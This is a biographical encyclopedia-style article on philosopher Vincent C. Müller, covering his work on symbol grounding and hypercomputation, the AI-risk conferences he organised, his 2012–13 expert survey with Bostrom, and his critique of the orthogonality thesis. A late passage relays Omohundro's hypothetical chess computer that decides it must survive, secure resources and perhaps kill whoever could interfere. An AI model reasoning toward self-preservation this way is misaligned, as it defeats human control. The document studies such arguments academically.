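# Vincent C. Müller: Career and Work in the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence

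## Education, academic posts and early philosophical work

Vincent C. Müller is a German philosopher of artificial intelligence (AI). He writes about whether machines can think, what computing is, and what people should and should not do with AI systems. Since 2022 he has held a chair at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU) in Bavaria. Readers outside philosophy tend to know him for a 2012–13 survey in which he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked AI experts when machines would match human professionals. He is also known for his entry on the ethics of AI in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* and for a paper with Michael Cannon against the usual argument that AI might cause human extinction. His early work asked how words come to refer to things, and much of his later writing on computers and minds grew out of that question.

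### Studies and posts

Müller began studying philosophy at Marburg in 1983, with linguistics and history as minor subjects, and moved to Hamburg two years later. He took a master's degree at King's College London in 1989–90, with a dissertation on negation in Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, and spent 1991–92 as a visiting research student at Linacre College, Oxford, under Rom Harré and Peter Hacker. After another year at King's, he returned to Hamburg to write a doctorate under Wolfgang Künne, on a scholarship from a graduate programme in cognitive science. These dates come from the curriculum vitae at the front of the resulting thesis, *Realismus und Referenz* (Müller 1999).

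Müller took a teaching job at the American College of Thessaloniki (ACT), the higher-education division of Anatolia College in Greece, in September 1998, before his oral doctoral examination in Hamburg on 7 July 1999. FAU's *What AI is, what it can be and what it should be* dates his appointment as professor to 1998, but his thesis lists him as an instructor that year. According to the Humboldt Foundation's *Vincent C. Müller*, he became assistant, associate and then full professor at Anatolia College after his doctorate.

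| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2019 | Anatolia College/ACT, Thessaloniki | Instructor, later professor |
| 2005–06 | Princeton University | Stanley J. Seeger Fellow |
| 2011–15 | University of Oxford | James Martin Research Fellow |
| 2016–22 | University of Leeds | University Academic Fellow |
| 2018–22 | Alan Turing Institute, London | Turing Fellow |
| 2019–22 | TU Eindhoven | Professor |
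| from 2022 | University of Erlangen-Nürnberg | Alexander von Humboldt Professor |

The table follows the dated list on Müller's own website. His posts at Princeton and Oxford and his first years at Leeds all fall within his time at ACT. The Humboldt Foundation gives a different end date for the Oxford fellowship (2014), and TU Eindhoven gives a different start date for the Turing fellowship (September 2019). Older profiles list the Leeds and Turing Institute posts as current, but according to TU Eindhoven both ended in June 2022. TU Eindhoven lists him as a visiting professor without salary. This role is missing from *Prof. Dr. Vincent Cornelius Müller*, the newer profile from PAIR, his research centre in Erlangen.

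### Putnam, realism and kinds

Müller's first large work was a German edition of essays by Hilary Putnam, the Harvard philosopher of language, mind and science. He chose and translated ten essays for *Von einem realistischen Standpunkt* ("From a Realist Point of View", 1993), aiming for the German that Putnam would have written as a native speaker, and tracked down the references that Putnam had left out. In *Einleitung*, the volume's introduction, Müller (1993) gave two reasons why Germans hardly read Putnam, whom many Americans considered the most important living philosopher. The first was that Putnam had spent decades attacking logical positivism, the doctrine that all knowledge comes down to sense experience plus logic, which had never really taken hold in Germany. The second was that he had written no single main work to translate.

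One puzzle recurs in the early essays. If "electron" means whatever fits a certain list of properties, then Niels Bohr's theory in 1911 was about nothing, because his list contained mistakes and no particle fitted it. Putnam answered that electrons themselves help to fix what the word refers to, through a causal chain that leads back to the occasions on which people introduced it. He later found this insufficient, because a word stands in many causal relations and any theory meant to single out the right one can itself be interpreted in several ways. He moved to "internal realism", the view that what counts as an object and what a word refers to are settled within a theory, and that nobody can step outside all theories to compare words with the world as it is in itself. With this came "conceptual relativity", the claim that the same situation can be described in several equally good ways.

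In his doctoral thesis, Müller tried to clarify the debate about realism that Putnam had done much to provoke. He had planned to ask what vagueness implies for realism, but found that he could not say what realism was. He quotes the philosopher Anthony Grayling, who holds that someone who announces "I am a realist" has done little more than clear his throat. Müller takes realism to be the claim that a kind of thing, such as gold, lemons or money, exists independently of what humans can know or mean. He uses two questions to determine someone's position on a given kind.

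- Is the kind natural? Does it hold together by itself, so that the world decides what belongs to it, or did people draw the boundary?
- Is it relative to a conceptual scheme? Relativity can be strong, so that no type of concept has any privilege over the others, or weak, so that some types are privileged but none is the only adequate one.

There are two answers to whether a kind is natural and three to how relative it is to a scheme (none, weak, strong). Müller keeps three of the six combinations. Classical realists about a kind think that it is natural and that only one scheme is right. Antirealists think that people made the kind and that relativity is strong. Moderate realists think that the kind is natural but that more than one scheme of natural kinds is acceptable. For example, biologists might group organisms by ancestry for one purpose and by ability to interbreed for another, and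 hold that both groupings are real.

Müller rejects the other three combinations as inconsistent, though he concedes in a footnote that he has not fully refuted one of them, in which there are no natural kinds and relativity is only weak. On his scheme, nobody can be a realist about every kind, because anyone can invent a kind such as "things that enjoyed sitting in the sun today", and an argument against classical realism no longer counts as an argument for antirealism. Vagueness, his starting point, decides little. Early hominids shade into modern humans without a sharp line, and Müller sees no reason why nature should not leave borderline cases. He leaves it to the people who argue about electrons, fish, prime numbers or just actions to decide which option is right for each.

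### Computers in Thessaloniki

In Greece, Müller also used computers for practical work on dictionaries and poetry. In *Publications*, the annotated list on his website, he describes two dictionary projects for the Centre for the Greek Language. One team had to turn a database-like file into a printed book, and the other had to turn a formatted text into a web database. Both conversions relied on clues in the text to the kind of information each piece contained. Müller concluded that human readers and machines both need to sort information by kind before they can use it. In 2003, he, Ioannis Kazazis and Evina Sistakou published a concordance to the Greek poet George Seferis, an alphabetical index of every principal word in the poems with its location and context. It covers about 9,500 different words in 39,000 occurrences and fills 804 pages.

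By then he was also writing on AI. In a 2006 article for a Greek magazine, he asked why fifty years of AI research had not yet succeeded, and wrote that he expected no radical progress until people learned much more about the brain. That forecast was wrong, and in a 2018 article Müller himself named the exponential growth of computing speed and data as the decisive factors in AI's progress up to then. He also wrote in the 2006 article that there are very good reasons to say the mind is not a computer, and in 2009 he set out one of them in detail.

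### The symbol grounding dilemma

Computationalism is the view that the mind is a digital computer and that thinking is computing. In *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, Müller (2009) takes this to mean that computation is sufficient for mental states and causes them in humans. A computer's ability to model thought does not establish this view, just as its ability to model a hurricane does not show that the hurricane is computing.

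A computer works on symbols according to explicit rules. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how any of these symbols come to mean something to the system itself, and not just to the people who use it. Müller's argument is a dilemma: the symbols over which the mind computes either already have meaning or they do not.

According to the "language of thought" theory of Jerry Fodor, a student of Putnam's, thinking is the manipulation of sentence-like representations in the head. On this theory, thinking requires meaningful symbols, so it cannot be what gives them their meaning. A newborn who thinks in this way must therefore already have meaningful symbols, a view called semantic nativism. Fodor accepted nativism, but many who liked the rest of his theory considered it optional. Müller argues that anyone who accepts the rest of the theory must accept nativism too.

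Müller holds that a computer can process symbols that have no meaning for it. Some philosophers think this is impossible, because a processor has to understand its program at least well enough to execute it. In reply, he distinguishes three levels at which a computer can be described. Physically, it consists of switches or transistors that act on one another. Syntactically, these are tokens of types, such as 0 and 1, which change according to an algorithm. Symbolically, they stand for numbers, words or pictures, but the machine runs just as well if nobody describes it at this level. A computer behaves in accordance with rules, as a vending machine does when it takes coins and releases a can, but it does not follow them as a person who understands them does.

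Purely syntactic computing is therefore possible, but could such a system acquire meaning? Müller draws on the later Putnam to reject the obvious proposal, that the system's symbol for gold means gold because gold causes it. Tokens of the word "gold" also stand in causal relations to jewellers' shops, chemistry textbooks and undiscovered fake gold. The word refers to the metal because speakers intend it to. A system whose symbols are still meaningless has no intentions, desires or beliefs, so it lacks what it needs to start acquiring meaning, and computationalism again leads to semantic nativism.

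Müller uses the result to strengthen John Searle's Chinese room argument, the best-known argument in the area. Searle imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for handling Chinese characters and producing correct answers without understanding any Chinese. Müller thinks that Searle granted his opponents too much, because the man in the room understands the instructions, knows that Chinese is a language and may want to learn it. A syntactic machine has none of these advantages, and Müller suggests that the crucial thing it lacks is desire. He does not claim any limit on what syntactic computing can achieve, so a machine that performs superbly is no counterexample. Nor does his argument show that computationalism is false, since someone who accepts innate meaning, as Fodor did, can accept the whole argument.

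Müller had helped to develop a serious objection to the second half of the dilemma. In a conference paper dated 2002 in his list, he and Athanassios Raftopoulos asked how a perceiver picks out "that thing" in a scene. They answered that attention to a place or an object opens an "object file", a running record that vision uses to keep track of one thing. On their account, this happens causally, from the bottom up and before any concepts are involved, and they offered it as a step towards solving the grounding problem. If they were right, a system could pick out things first and acquire full-blown intentions later.

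In 2009 Müller ruled out this route by listing attention, object tracking and object files among the processes that already involve meaning, which a syntactic system may not use. He did not argue for including them, although ruling out the route depends on it. Tracking software in a robot can lock on to a moving cup without wanting anything. Müller could again use Putnam's point that whether the robot tracks the cup, its front surface or a patch of blue depends on who is describing the robot. But this assumes that only an intention can settle what the robot tracks. On evolutionary theories of meaning, natural selection can settle such questions, because a state stands for whatever selection shaped it to track. Müller needs an argument against these theories, which the dilemma alone does not provide.

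In a short comment of 2011, Müller called it misleading to ask how a purely computational mind could acquire meaningful symbols, roughly the question he had asked two years earlier. In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2015), he concludes that the only sensible problem is how to explain and reproduce the behavioural ability and function of meaning in artificial agents. Schweizer, in *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*, goes further and proposes giving up intentionality, the "aboutness" of mental states, as the criterion for having a mind.

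### Infinitely many steps in one second

All of this presupposes an account of what computers can do. The standard account is the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, Alan Turing's simple model of a programmable computer, can compute whatever a step-by-step procedure can compute. The philosopher Jack Copeland has argued that the thesis concerns only what humans can compute and that machines might be able to do more, which is called "hypercomputing". If he were right, "the mind is a computer" would be a looser claim than most people think. In *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, Müller (2011) examines the Zeno machine, the proposal for hypercomputing that philosophers discuss most.

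A Zeno machine takes half a second over its first step, a quarter over its second, an eighth over its third, and so on. After n steps the time elapsed is

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/2^n = 1 − 1/2^n seconds.

The total time gets arbitrarily close to one second but never reaches it after finitely many steps. After a full second, the machine has completed infinitely many steps. A Turing machine that searches the decimals of pi for a pattern can report that it has found the pattern, but it can never report that the pattern is absent, because it would first have to finish an infinite search. With a Zeno machine, one could fit a lamp that comes on if the pattern turns up, and check after one second whether it is lit.

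Müller's difficulty is with reading the Zeno machine's result once it has finished. In 1954 James Thomson imagined a lamp that somebody switches on and off infinitely often within a finite time, and argued that afterwards it could be neither on nor off. Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that the description covers only the moments before the end and implies nothing about the lamp afterwards. Most philosophers think Benacerraf was right. But Müller points out that this reply leaves the Zeno machine without a result. If nothing follows about the lamp's state at one second, that state is not the output of the computation, and a machine that necessarily has no output does not compute.

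To get an output, one has to add a rule that connects the steps with what comes after them. Müller's rule is that the indicator changes if and only if the program changes it. He then has the machine calculate pi and write each digit into a single memory cell, overwriting the previous one. The cell holds 3 at 0.5 seconds, 1 at 0.75 and 4 at 0.875. By the rule, at one second it must hold some digit that the program wrote.

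1. If that was the last digit the program computed, pi has a last digit, which is false.
2. If it was not the last, the program computed another one afterwards and overwrote it, so the cell does not hold it.

Either way there is a contradiction. Without the rule the machine has no output, and with the rule it runs into impossible results.

A defender will object that the pi machine is an unfair example, because its cell changes infinitely often, while the search lamp changes at most once and neither "on" nor "off" contradicts anything. Müller therefore looks for a principle that would forbid the pi machine but permit the search lamp. He considers three: that nothing can be the effect of infinitely many causes, that nothing can have infinitely many effects, and that whatever changes infinitely often must then cease to exist. He argues that each would also rule out the search lamp. If the lamp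 stays dark, its darkness is an answer only if it results from all of the infinitely many steps.

This part is weaker than the contradiction about pi. A defender can stipulate that the indicator shows whatever value it has settled on, and shows nothing if it never settles. The lamp settles and the cell does not, so the rule separates them without contradiction. Müller would fairly want to know what mechanism makes a physical lamp obey such a rule, but that question concerns physics and causes more than logic. He describes his aim as shifting the burden of proof, and he has done that much. He also limits his target to digital machines, since he thinks there is good reason to believe that analogue devices could compute functions no Turing machine can. In an earlier review, *Zeno machines and hypercomputation*, Potgieter (2006) likewise suggested toning down the claims that somebody had broken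 the "Turing barrier".

### Erlangen

In his last ten years at ACT, Müller became as much an organiser as an author, through the European research network EUCog and the conference series PT-AI. This work and his writing on ethics brought him back to Germany with an Alexander von Humboldt Professorship, a research prize that German universities use to recruit scholars who work abroad. TU Eindhoven dates his award to 19 October 2021, and he took up the chair in 2022. The award is worth €3.5 million, which Müller dates to 2022–27, and the post is permanent. His website also lists about €1.5 million from FAU, but the university's articles about him mention only the €3.5 million.

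According to FAU's *The philosophy of artificial intelligence*, the money will fund a handbook on the philosophy of AI, a book on whether machines can think, and a new research centre. Müller's publication list gives both books as forthcoming with Oxford University Press. The Humboldt Foundation wants him to help develop a guiding vision of "humane AI" for Germany, which FAU explains as an intelligence that genuinely serves human purposes. This offers little guidance as a programme, because people's purposes conflict and the phrase does not settle whose should count. More concretely, the foundation expects links between the technical subjects and the humanities, contacts with industry and public administration, and cooperation with the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits on trustworthy AI systems.

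Müller directs the Centre for Philosophy and AI Research (PAIR). According to his website, it has six postdoctoral and six doctoral researchers. Sascha Fink, the director of research, works on the philosophy of mind and AI. Among the research fellows, Björn Lundgren works on AI ethics, Hadeel Naeem on ethics and the theory of knowledge, Ian Robertson on embodied cognition, and Brandon Ashby on extending the senses. Doctoral topics include artificial consciousness (Christian de Weerd), human autonomy (Eleonora Catena), political AI ethics (Ibifuro Jaja) and "instrumental convergence" (Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum), the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar means. Müller is also a principal investigator in a research cluster on human rights, which has €32 million for 2026–32.

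In 2025 the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP) gave Müller its Covey Award for senior scholars. According to Daily Nous' *Müller Wins Covey Award*, the prize is named after Preston Covey (1942–2006), a philosopher known for bringing computing and philosophy together. The board recognised Müller's work on the ethics of AI and robots, the nature of computation and cognition, and the philosophical significance of AI, according to IACAP's *2025 Covey Award Winner*. It also cited his "sustained role in leading and organizing the philosophical community" on these subjects.

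## Research networks, conferences and the survey of AI experts

The organising work for which IACAP honoured Müller began with EUCog, a European research network for people who study or build "artificial cognitive systems", machines meant to perceive, learn and act with some independence. Müller coordinated the network from ACT between 2009 and 2014, and it helped to pay for the first of his conferences on the philosophy of AI. Many of the respondents to his survey with Bostrom came from those conferences.

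### EUCog

The European Commission had already funded a network called euCognition, which, according to CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, aimed to bring different disciplines together to work on cognitive systems. EUCogII took over in February 2009. Its organisers thought the field was fragmented and lacked a clear agenda. According to CORDIS, they planned about 30 events where more than 1,000 participants would step back from daily research and talk to people outside their specialism.

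EUCog was open to anyone who did research in a relevant area. By its own description, it had nearly 900 researchers and offered to pay for meetings, workshops, members' trips to academic events and exchanges between faculties. Eight institutions ran EUCogII, including the universities of Sussex, Zurich, Skövde and the Balearic Islands, with Anatolia College as coordinator. Much of the coordination was administrative. The plan for EUCogIII on CORDIS has separate work packages for academic coordination and for managing finances and events. The remaining packages cover outreach, links with industry and neighbouring fields, the education of doctoral students, and online resources.

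EUCogII cost a total of €2.84 million, of which the Commission paid €1,908,337, according to *EUCogII*, a republished copy of the project data. Müller gives a slightly lower figure of €1.8 million, with €1.7 million for Anatolia College. EUCogIII ran from November 2011 to December 2014, according to TU Wien's *EUCogIII*. Müller gives a figure of €2 million for this project, with €1.64 million for the college. These large shares suggest that the college paid for events and travel centrally instead of dividing the money among the partners.

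The network also tried to identify what the field should work on. In *Challenges for artificial cognitive systems*, Gomila and Müller (2012) drew on three workshops, in Cortona, Rapperswil and Oxford, and on talks at the network's plenary meetings. In October 2013 Müller and Ron Chrisley of Sussex organised a members' conference on the social and ethical aspects of cognitive systems. Its announcement, EUCog's *23-24 October 2013*, mentions effects on work, transport, healthcare and the military, and on people's idea of what it is to be human.

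When the funding ended, the members carried on as the European Association for Cognitive Systems. Müller chaired the association, which had about 1,000 members, according to the preface to *Cognitive Robot Architectures*, the proceedings of its December 2016 conference in Vienna. He and his co-editors accepted 43 of the 49 submissions, 18 as papers and 25 as posters. The group met again in Zürich in November 2017, by then under the name European Society for Cognitive Systems (Hafez, 2017). In 2025 IACAP still listed Müller as the society's president.

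### The conferences on the philosophy of AI

Müller opened the conference series "Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence" in Thessaloniki on 3 and 4 October 2011. EUCog was a sponsor, and four of the thirteen invited speakers came from its partner universities. The three keynote speakers were James Moor, the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer, and Hubert Dreyfus, for decades the best-known philosophical critic of AI. Bostrom also spoke. The conference announcement included a call for a joint effort that "must centrally involve AI researchers".

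The meeting was about what should follow "classical" AI, which treats thinking as computation over internal representations. In his *Introduction* to the resulting journal issue, Müller (2012) described three directions. Some researchers wanted to build on AI's technical successes and revive the old goal of general intelligence. Others rejected representation and stressed the body and its interaction with the world. A third group started from neuroscience, or looked for intelligence in systems wider than a single agent. Müller noted that it had become acceptable to discuss machines surpassing human intelligence. He also thought it risky to ignore the basic problems merely because the systems were improving.

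That issue of *Minds and Machines*, which Müller edited, contained five papers besides the introduction. In "The Superintelligent Will", one of the main sources of the case for existential risk from AI, Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Dreyfus's paper, one of the main attacks on AI's ambitions, was a history of "first step fallacies", in which researchers mistook an early success for the first step on a continuous path to general intelligence. Ten years later, Müller and Cannon criticized the orthogonality thesis in their own paper.

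The second conference, in Oxford in September 2013, had a wider range of speakers. PT-AI lists talks by Daniel Dennett on what kind of computer a brain might be, Stuart Russell on rationality, Luciano Floridi on how people adapt the world to suit AI, Murray Shanahan on consciousness, and Theodore Berger on a memory prosthesis.

| Meeting | Where the papers appeared |
|---|---|
| Thessaloniki, 2011 | *Minds and Machines* (2012) and a Springer volume (2013) |
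| Oxford, 2013 | *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) |
| Leeds, 2017 | *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence 2017* (2018) |
| Gothenburg, 2021 | *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence 2021* (2022) |
| Erlangen, 2023 | *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence: The State of the Art* (2026) |
| Amsterdam, 2025 | the journal *Philosophy of AI* |

By 2023 the series, now called PhAI, had become selective. The Society for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence's *Philosophy of AI Conference (PhAI 2023)* reports 181 submissions for the Erlangen meeting, of which the organisers accepted 18%. Shimizu and Miyahara (2024), reporting on the meeting for a Japanese journal, counted 29 talks, 19 posters and four keynote lectures, one by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson.

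The latest meeting took place at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam on 23 and 24 October 2025, with Markus Kneer, Mona Simion and Emily Sullivan as invited speakers. The Society for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence chose to publish the papers in a journal instead of another book. This should spare authors a long wait, because the Oxford and Erlangen volumes each took more than two years. PT-AI already has web pages for a meeting in 2027.

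### The collections on AI risk

In December 2012, Müller and Bostrom's institute in Oxford hosted two linked conferences. One belonged to an existing series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose participants want AI research to return to its original goal of general ability. The other, which Müller and Bostrom organised, dealt with the impacts and risks of AGI. Nearly all of the 111 participants came for both, and only seven registered for the risk conference alone.

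Müller edited two collections of the resulting papers. *Risks of artificial general intelligence* (2014) was a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* with nine papers and an editorial. The book *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) added chapters by Daniel Dewey and Mark Bishop.

The contributors disagreed about how serious the risks were and what to do about them. Bishop called his chapter "The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI". Steve Omohundro wrote about autonomous technology and the greater human good, and Roman Yampolskiy about how to keep an intelligent agent from tampering with its own utility function, the measure of what it is trying to achieve. Ben Goertzel, who wanted to build general AI, proposed a system meant to keep its goals as it improved itself. Miles Brundage examined the limits of programming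 ethics into machines, Anders Sandberg considered the ethics of simulating whole brains, and Dewey discussed long-term strategies against a sudden takeoff.

In his editorial for the book, Müller wrote that AI significantly surpassing human intelligence would pose a significant risk for humanity, and that it was time to consider this risk. He later criticized the standard argument for it, after spending several years giving the argument's defenders a place to publish.

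### Journal, society and advisory roles

Müller co-founded and chairs the Society for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence, and co-edits the journal *Philosophy of AI*. He also organised IACAP's 2014 conference in Thessaloniki.

He is the editor of the *Oxford Handbook of the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*. The publication list describes the handbook as forthcoming, but it may be out of date. It also describes the Erlangen conference volume, *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, as forthcoming, while PAIR and the library record both date that volume to 2026.

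Outside philosophy, Müller chairs the group on ethical, legal and socio-economic issues at euRobotics, the European robotics association. According to his profile at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), he belongs to its expert group on AI risk and accountability and to its wider network of AI experts. He has also served as an expert for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. These posts are advisory, and governments decide whether to follow the experts' recommendations.

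### What the survey asked

The survey came from the same circle. Bostrom was writing his book *Superintelligence*, and he and Müller wanted to know what AI experts thought about its subject. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) describes earlier polls as small or confined to one group. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, in which Müller took part, 41% of 123 participants thought that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said "never". In a 2011 poll of 35 people at an Oxford conference on machine intelligence, the median estimate for a 50% chance of human-level machines was 2050.

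Müller and Bostrom avoided "human-level", "singularity" and other terms that might put some people off. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that matches or beats a typical human in "most human professions". In hindsight they wished they had specified what "most" meant, since it could refer to most kinds of profession or to the professions in which most people work.

The online form had four main questions.

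1. Which research approaches might contribute most to such a machine? This question was partly there to make respondents think about what the task involves before they gave a date.
2. By what year would the respondent see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that such a machine exists, if science continues without major disruption? Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, or "never".
3. Once such a machine exists, how likely is it that within 2 years, and within 30, machines will far outdo every human in most professions?
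4. Once such a machine exists, how good or bad will the overall effect on humanity be in the long run? Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom put these questions to participants in the Thessaloniki conference (PT-AI), participants in the two Oxford conferences (AGI), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN), and the 100 most cited living authors in AI (TOP100). The years and the probabilities of superintelligence in this table are medians. The last column gives the sum of the mean probabilities of the two bad outcomes.

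| Group | Answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | Superintelligence within 30 years | Bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 35% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 36% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 19% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 31% |

According to the abstract, the even chance falls "around 2040-2050", a range that covers all four group medians, and the nine-in-ten chance falls at 2075. Experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after that and see about a one-in-three chance of a bad or extremely bad result.

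The date for an even chance is the most reliable of these figures, because the results for four very different groups were within ten years of one another. The date for a nine-in-ten chance is less reliable, because Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This hardly matters at 50%, where only 7 people answered "never", but 28 did at 90%. If "never" is counted as later than any year, the 90% median becomes the date by which about 60% of those who named a year expected the machine, instead of half. That date cannot be earlier than 2075 and is probably later.

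The overall estimate for superintelligence within 30 years was 75%, but the groups disagreed: the most cited researchers put the probability at 50% and the AGI participants at 90%. They also differed on the probability of a bad outcome, which was about one in three among participants of the Oxford and Thessaloniki conferences and one in five among the Greek researchers and the most cited researchers. Weighting each group equally would give a total of about 28%. The question about outcomes concerned machines that match typical humans, although Müller and Bostrom report the answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence".

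### Who answered and who did not

Two-thirds of the responses came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. Response rates ranged from 65% among the AGI participants to 10% among the Greek researchers, a difference Müller and Bostrom link to how well each group knew them. The survey may have had fewer than 170 respondents, because anyone in two groups filled in the form once but was counted in both.

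People who think a survey's premise is confused are less likely to answer it. Dreyfus, whom Müller had invited to Thessaloniki, refused: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He added that any discussion of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of the failure of all work in AI.

To check whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from TOP100 expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's average. The one from PT-AI gave dates earlier than the group's mean but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that the sample is tiny, but they found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected a later date.

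The check was unlikely to find any non-response bias. People who give in to a second or third request are probably more like those who answered at once than like Dreyfus, and the other 25 never answered. The invitation letter had warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody answered, but 69% did not. The letter also said that the results would go into a book called *Superintelligence*, which may have put off the people whose doubts the survey most needed to record.

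Some respondents may have misread the form. Nearly 18% chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only two people, about 1%, said the machine would never have even a 10% chance of existing. Named respondents could add comments, and in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, the computer scientist Bart Selman called recent successes "both exciting and somewhat concerning".

### The forecast in hindsight

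Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts and not to produce well-founded predictions. Readers have used the dates as predictions all the same, and enough time has passed to compare them with later ones. (In August 2025 Müller and Bostrom posted the paper online again under the same title, but the answers are still those of 2012–13.)

Müller and Bostrom had hoped that someone would repeat their exact questionnaire, but Katja Grace and colleagues ran larger surveys with a different definition. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) reports answers from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by about 2061. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports answers from 2,778 researchers, that date was 2047. The small,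 lopsided sample of 2012–13 had come closer to the 2024 estimate than Grace's first survey did.

The agreement is partly luck, because the questions differ. In the later survey, Grace and colleagues also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable. The date for an even chance was 2116, almost 70 years after the date for every task. Müller and Bostrom had asked only when AI could do most professions as well as a typical worker, which is an easier target than either of Grace's, so one would expect earlier dates.

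By late 2026 the heads of several leading AI laboratories expected human-level systems within a few years. If they are right, the experts surveyed in 2012–13 were too cautious, whereas critics of the sample had feared they were too optimistic. Dreyfus would also be wrong about AI, though still right that the survey had a sampling problem. Even then, people may dispute whether a given system counts as high-level machine intelligence. Current AI can do much of a programmer's work but hardly any of a plumber's, so the answer depends on what "most" means, which Müller and Bostrom left open.

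The respondents were less perceptive about which methods would matter. Cognitive science was the most popular choice, picked by 48%. Between 35% and 40% chose each of artificial neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which together have produced most of the progress since. Whole brain emulation, a detailed copy of a human brain in software, was chosen by 46% of the AGI participants and none of the most cited authors. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave.

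Respondents to Grace's later survey gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The 2012–13 survey's figure for its worst category was 18%, but that is a mean, which a few very high answers can raise, and it includes the AGI participants, who averaged 24%. The most cited authors in the 2012–13 survey averaged 8%, so mainstream researchers may have changed their minds about catastrophe less than the drop from 18% to 5% suggests.

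Müller and Bostrom ended their paper with an argument that does not depend on the survey. They knew of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI would stop or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity, so they concluded that people should study the risks in advance. This argument is enough to justify research, but it does not show that catastrophe is likely.

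## The argument about superintelligence and existential risk

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Michael Cannon, whom he supervised at TU Eindhoven, examine the standard argument that AI poses an existential risk. They conclude that its two premises use the word "intelligence" in different senses, so the argument fails, although its conclusion may still be true. *Ratio* published the paper online in July 2021 and in print the following year.

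### The standard argument

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and people would soon fall far behind. Müller and Cannon condense the later literature, mainly Bostrom and Stuart Russell, into a three-line argument.

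1. There is a real prospect of superintelligent AI, and people could not control it (the singularity claim).
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity, which here means a risk of extinction.

The argument depends on the orthogonality thesis because a machine that was certain to be good would normally be no threat. The term "orthogonal" comes from geometry. On a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, every point would be a possible agent. In Bostrom's best-known example, a highly intelligent machine's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

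Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". The singularity claim concerns general intelligence, the human kind and more of it. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. Decision theory makes this notion exact. For each action a, the agent multiplies the utility u of every possible outcome o by the probability of that outcome given a, and adds up the results:

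EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected utility. A more intelligent agent estimates the probabilities better and considers more actions. Its designers specify its goals in the function u, and in the standard theory it never revises them.

An argument is invalid if a word changes meaning partway through, as in "Feathers are light, nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark." A defender might answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon reply that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part of a mind, while the singularity claim is about the whole mind.

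### Keeping to one sense

The obvious remedy is to use one sense of intelligence in both premises. Suppose that sense is general intelligence. People can step back from a goal, weigh it against others and give it up, sometimes on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to count grains of sand, for example, could come to think it a waste of a life. A mind that far exceeds ours should presumably be able to do the same. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis could claim that intelligent agents cannot or would not reflect on their goals, would never revise them after reflecting, or would revise them but still not act on the change. Müller and Cannon object that people sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so the thesis would need substantial new arguments.

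If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the problem is with the singularity claim. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human without endangering anyone, because they have no information about anything beyond the board. Steve Omohundro, in a paper that Müller published in 2014, imagined how a chess computer might become dangerous. The computer is told to maximise its performance and concludes that it needs more computing power and a secure electricity supply, that it must survive, and perhaps that it should kill everybody who could interfere. To reach these conclusions, it has to leave the "frame" of chess and reconsider what is relevant.

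Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine would need the general's ability to threaten humanity, and they see no reason why a machine with that ability would not also ask whether a goal such as winning at chess matters.

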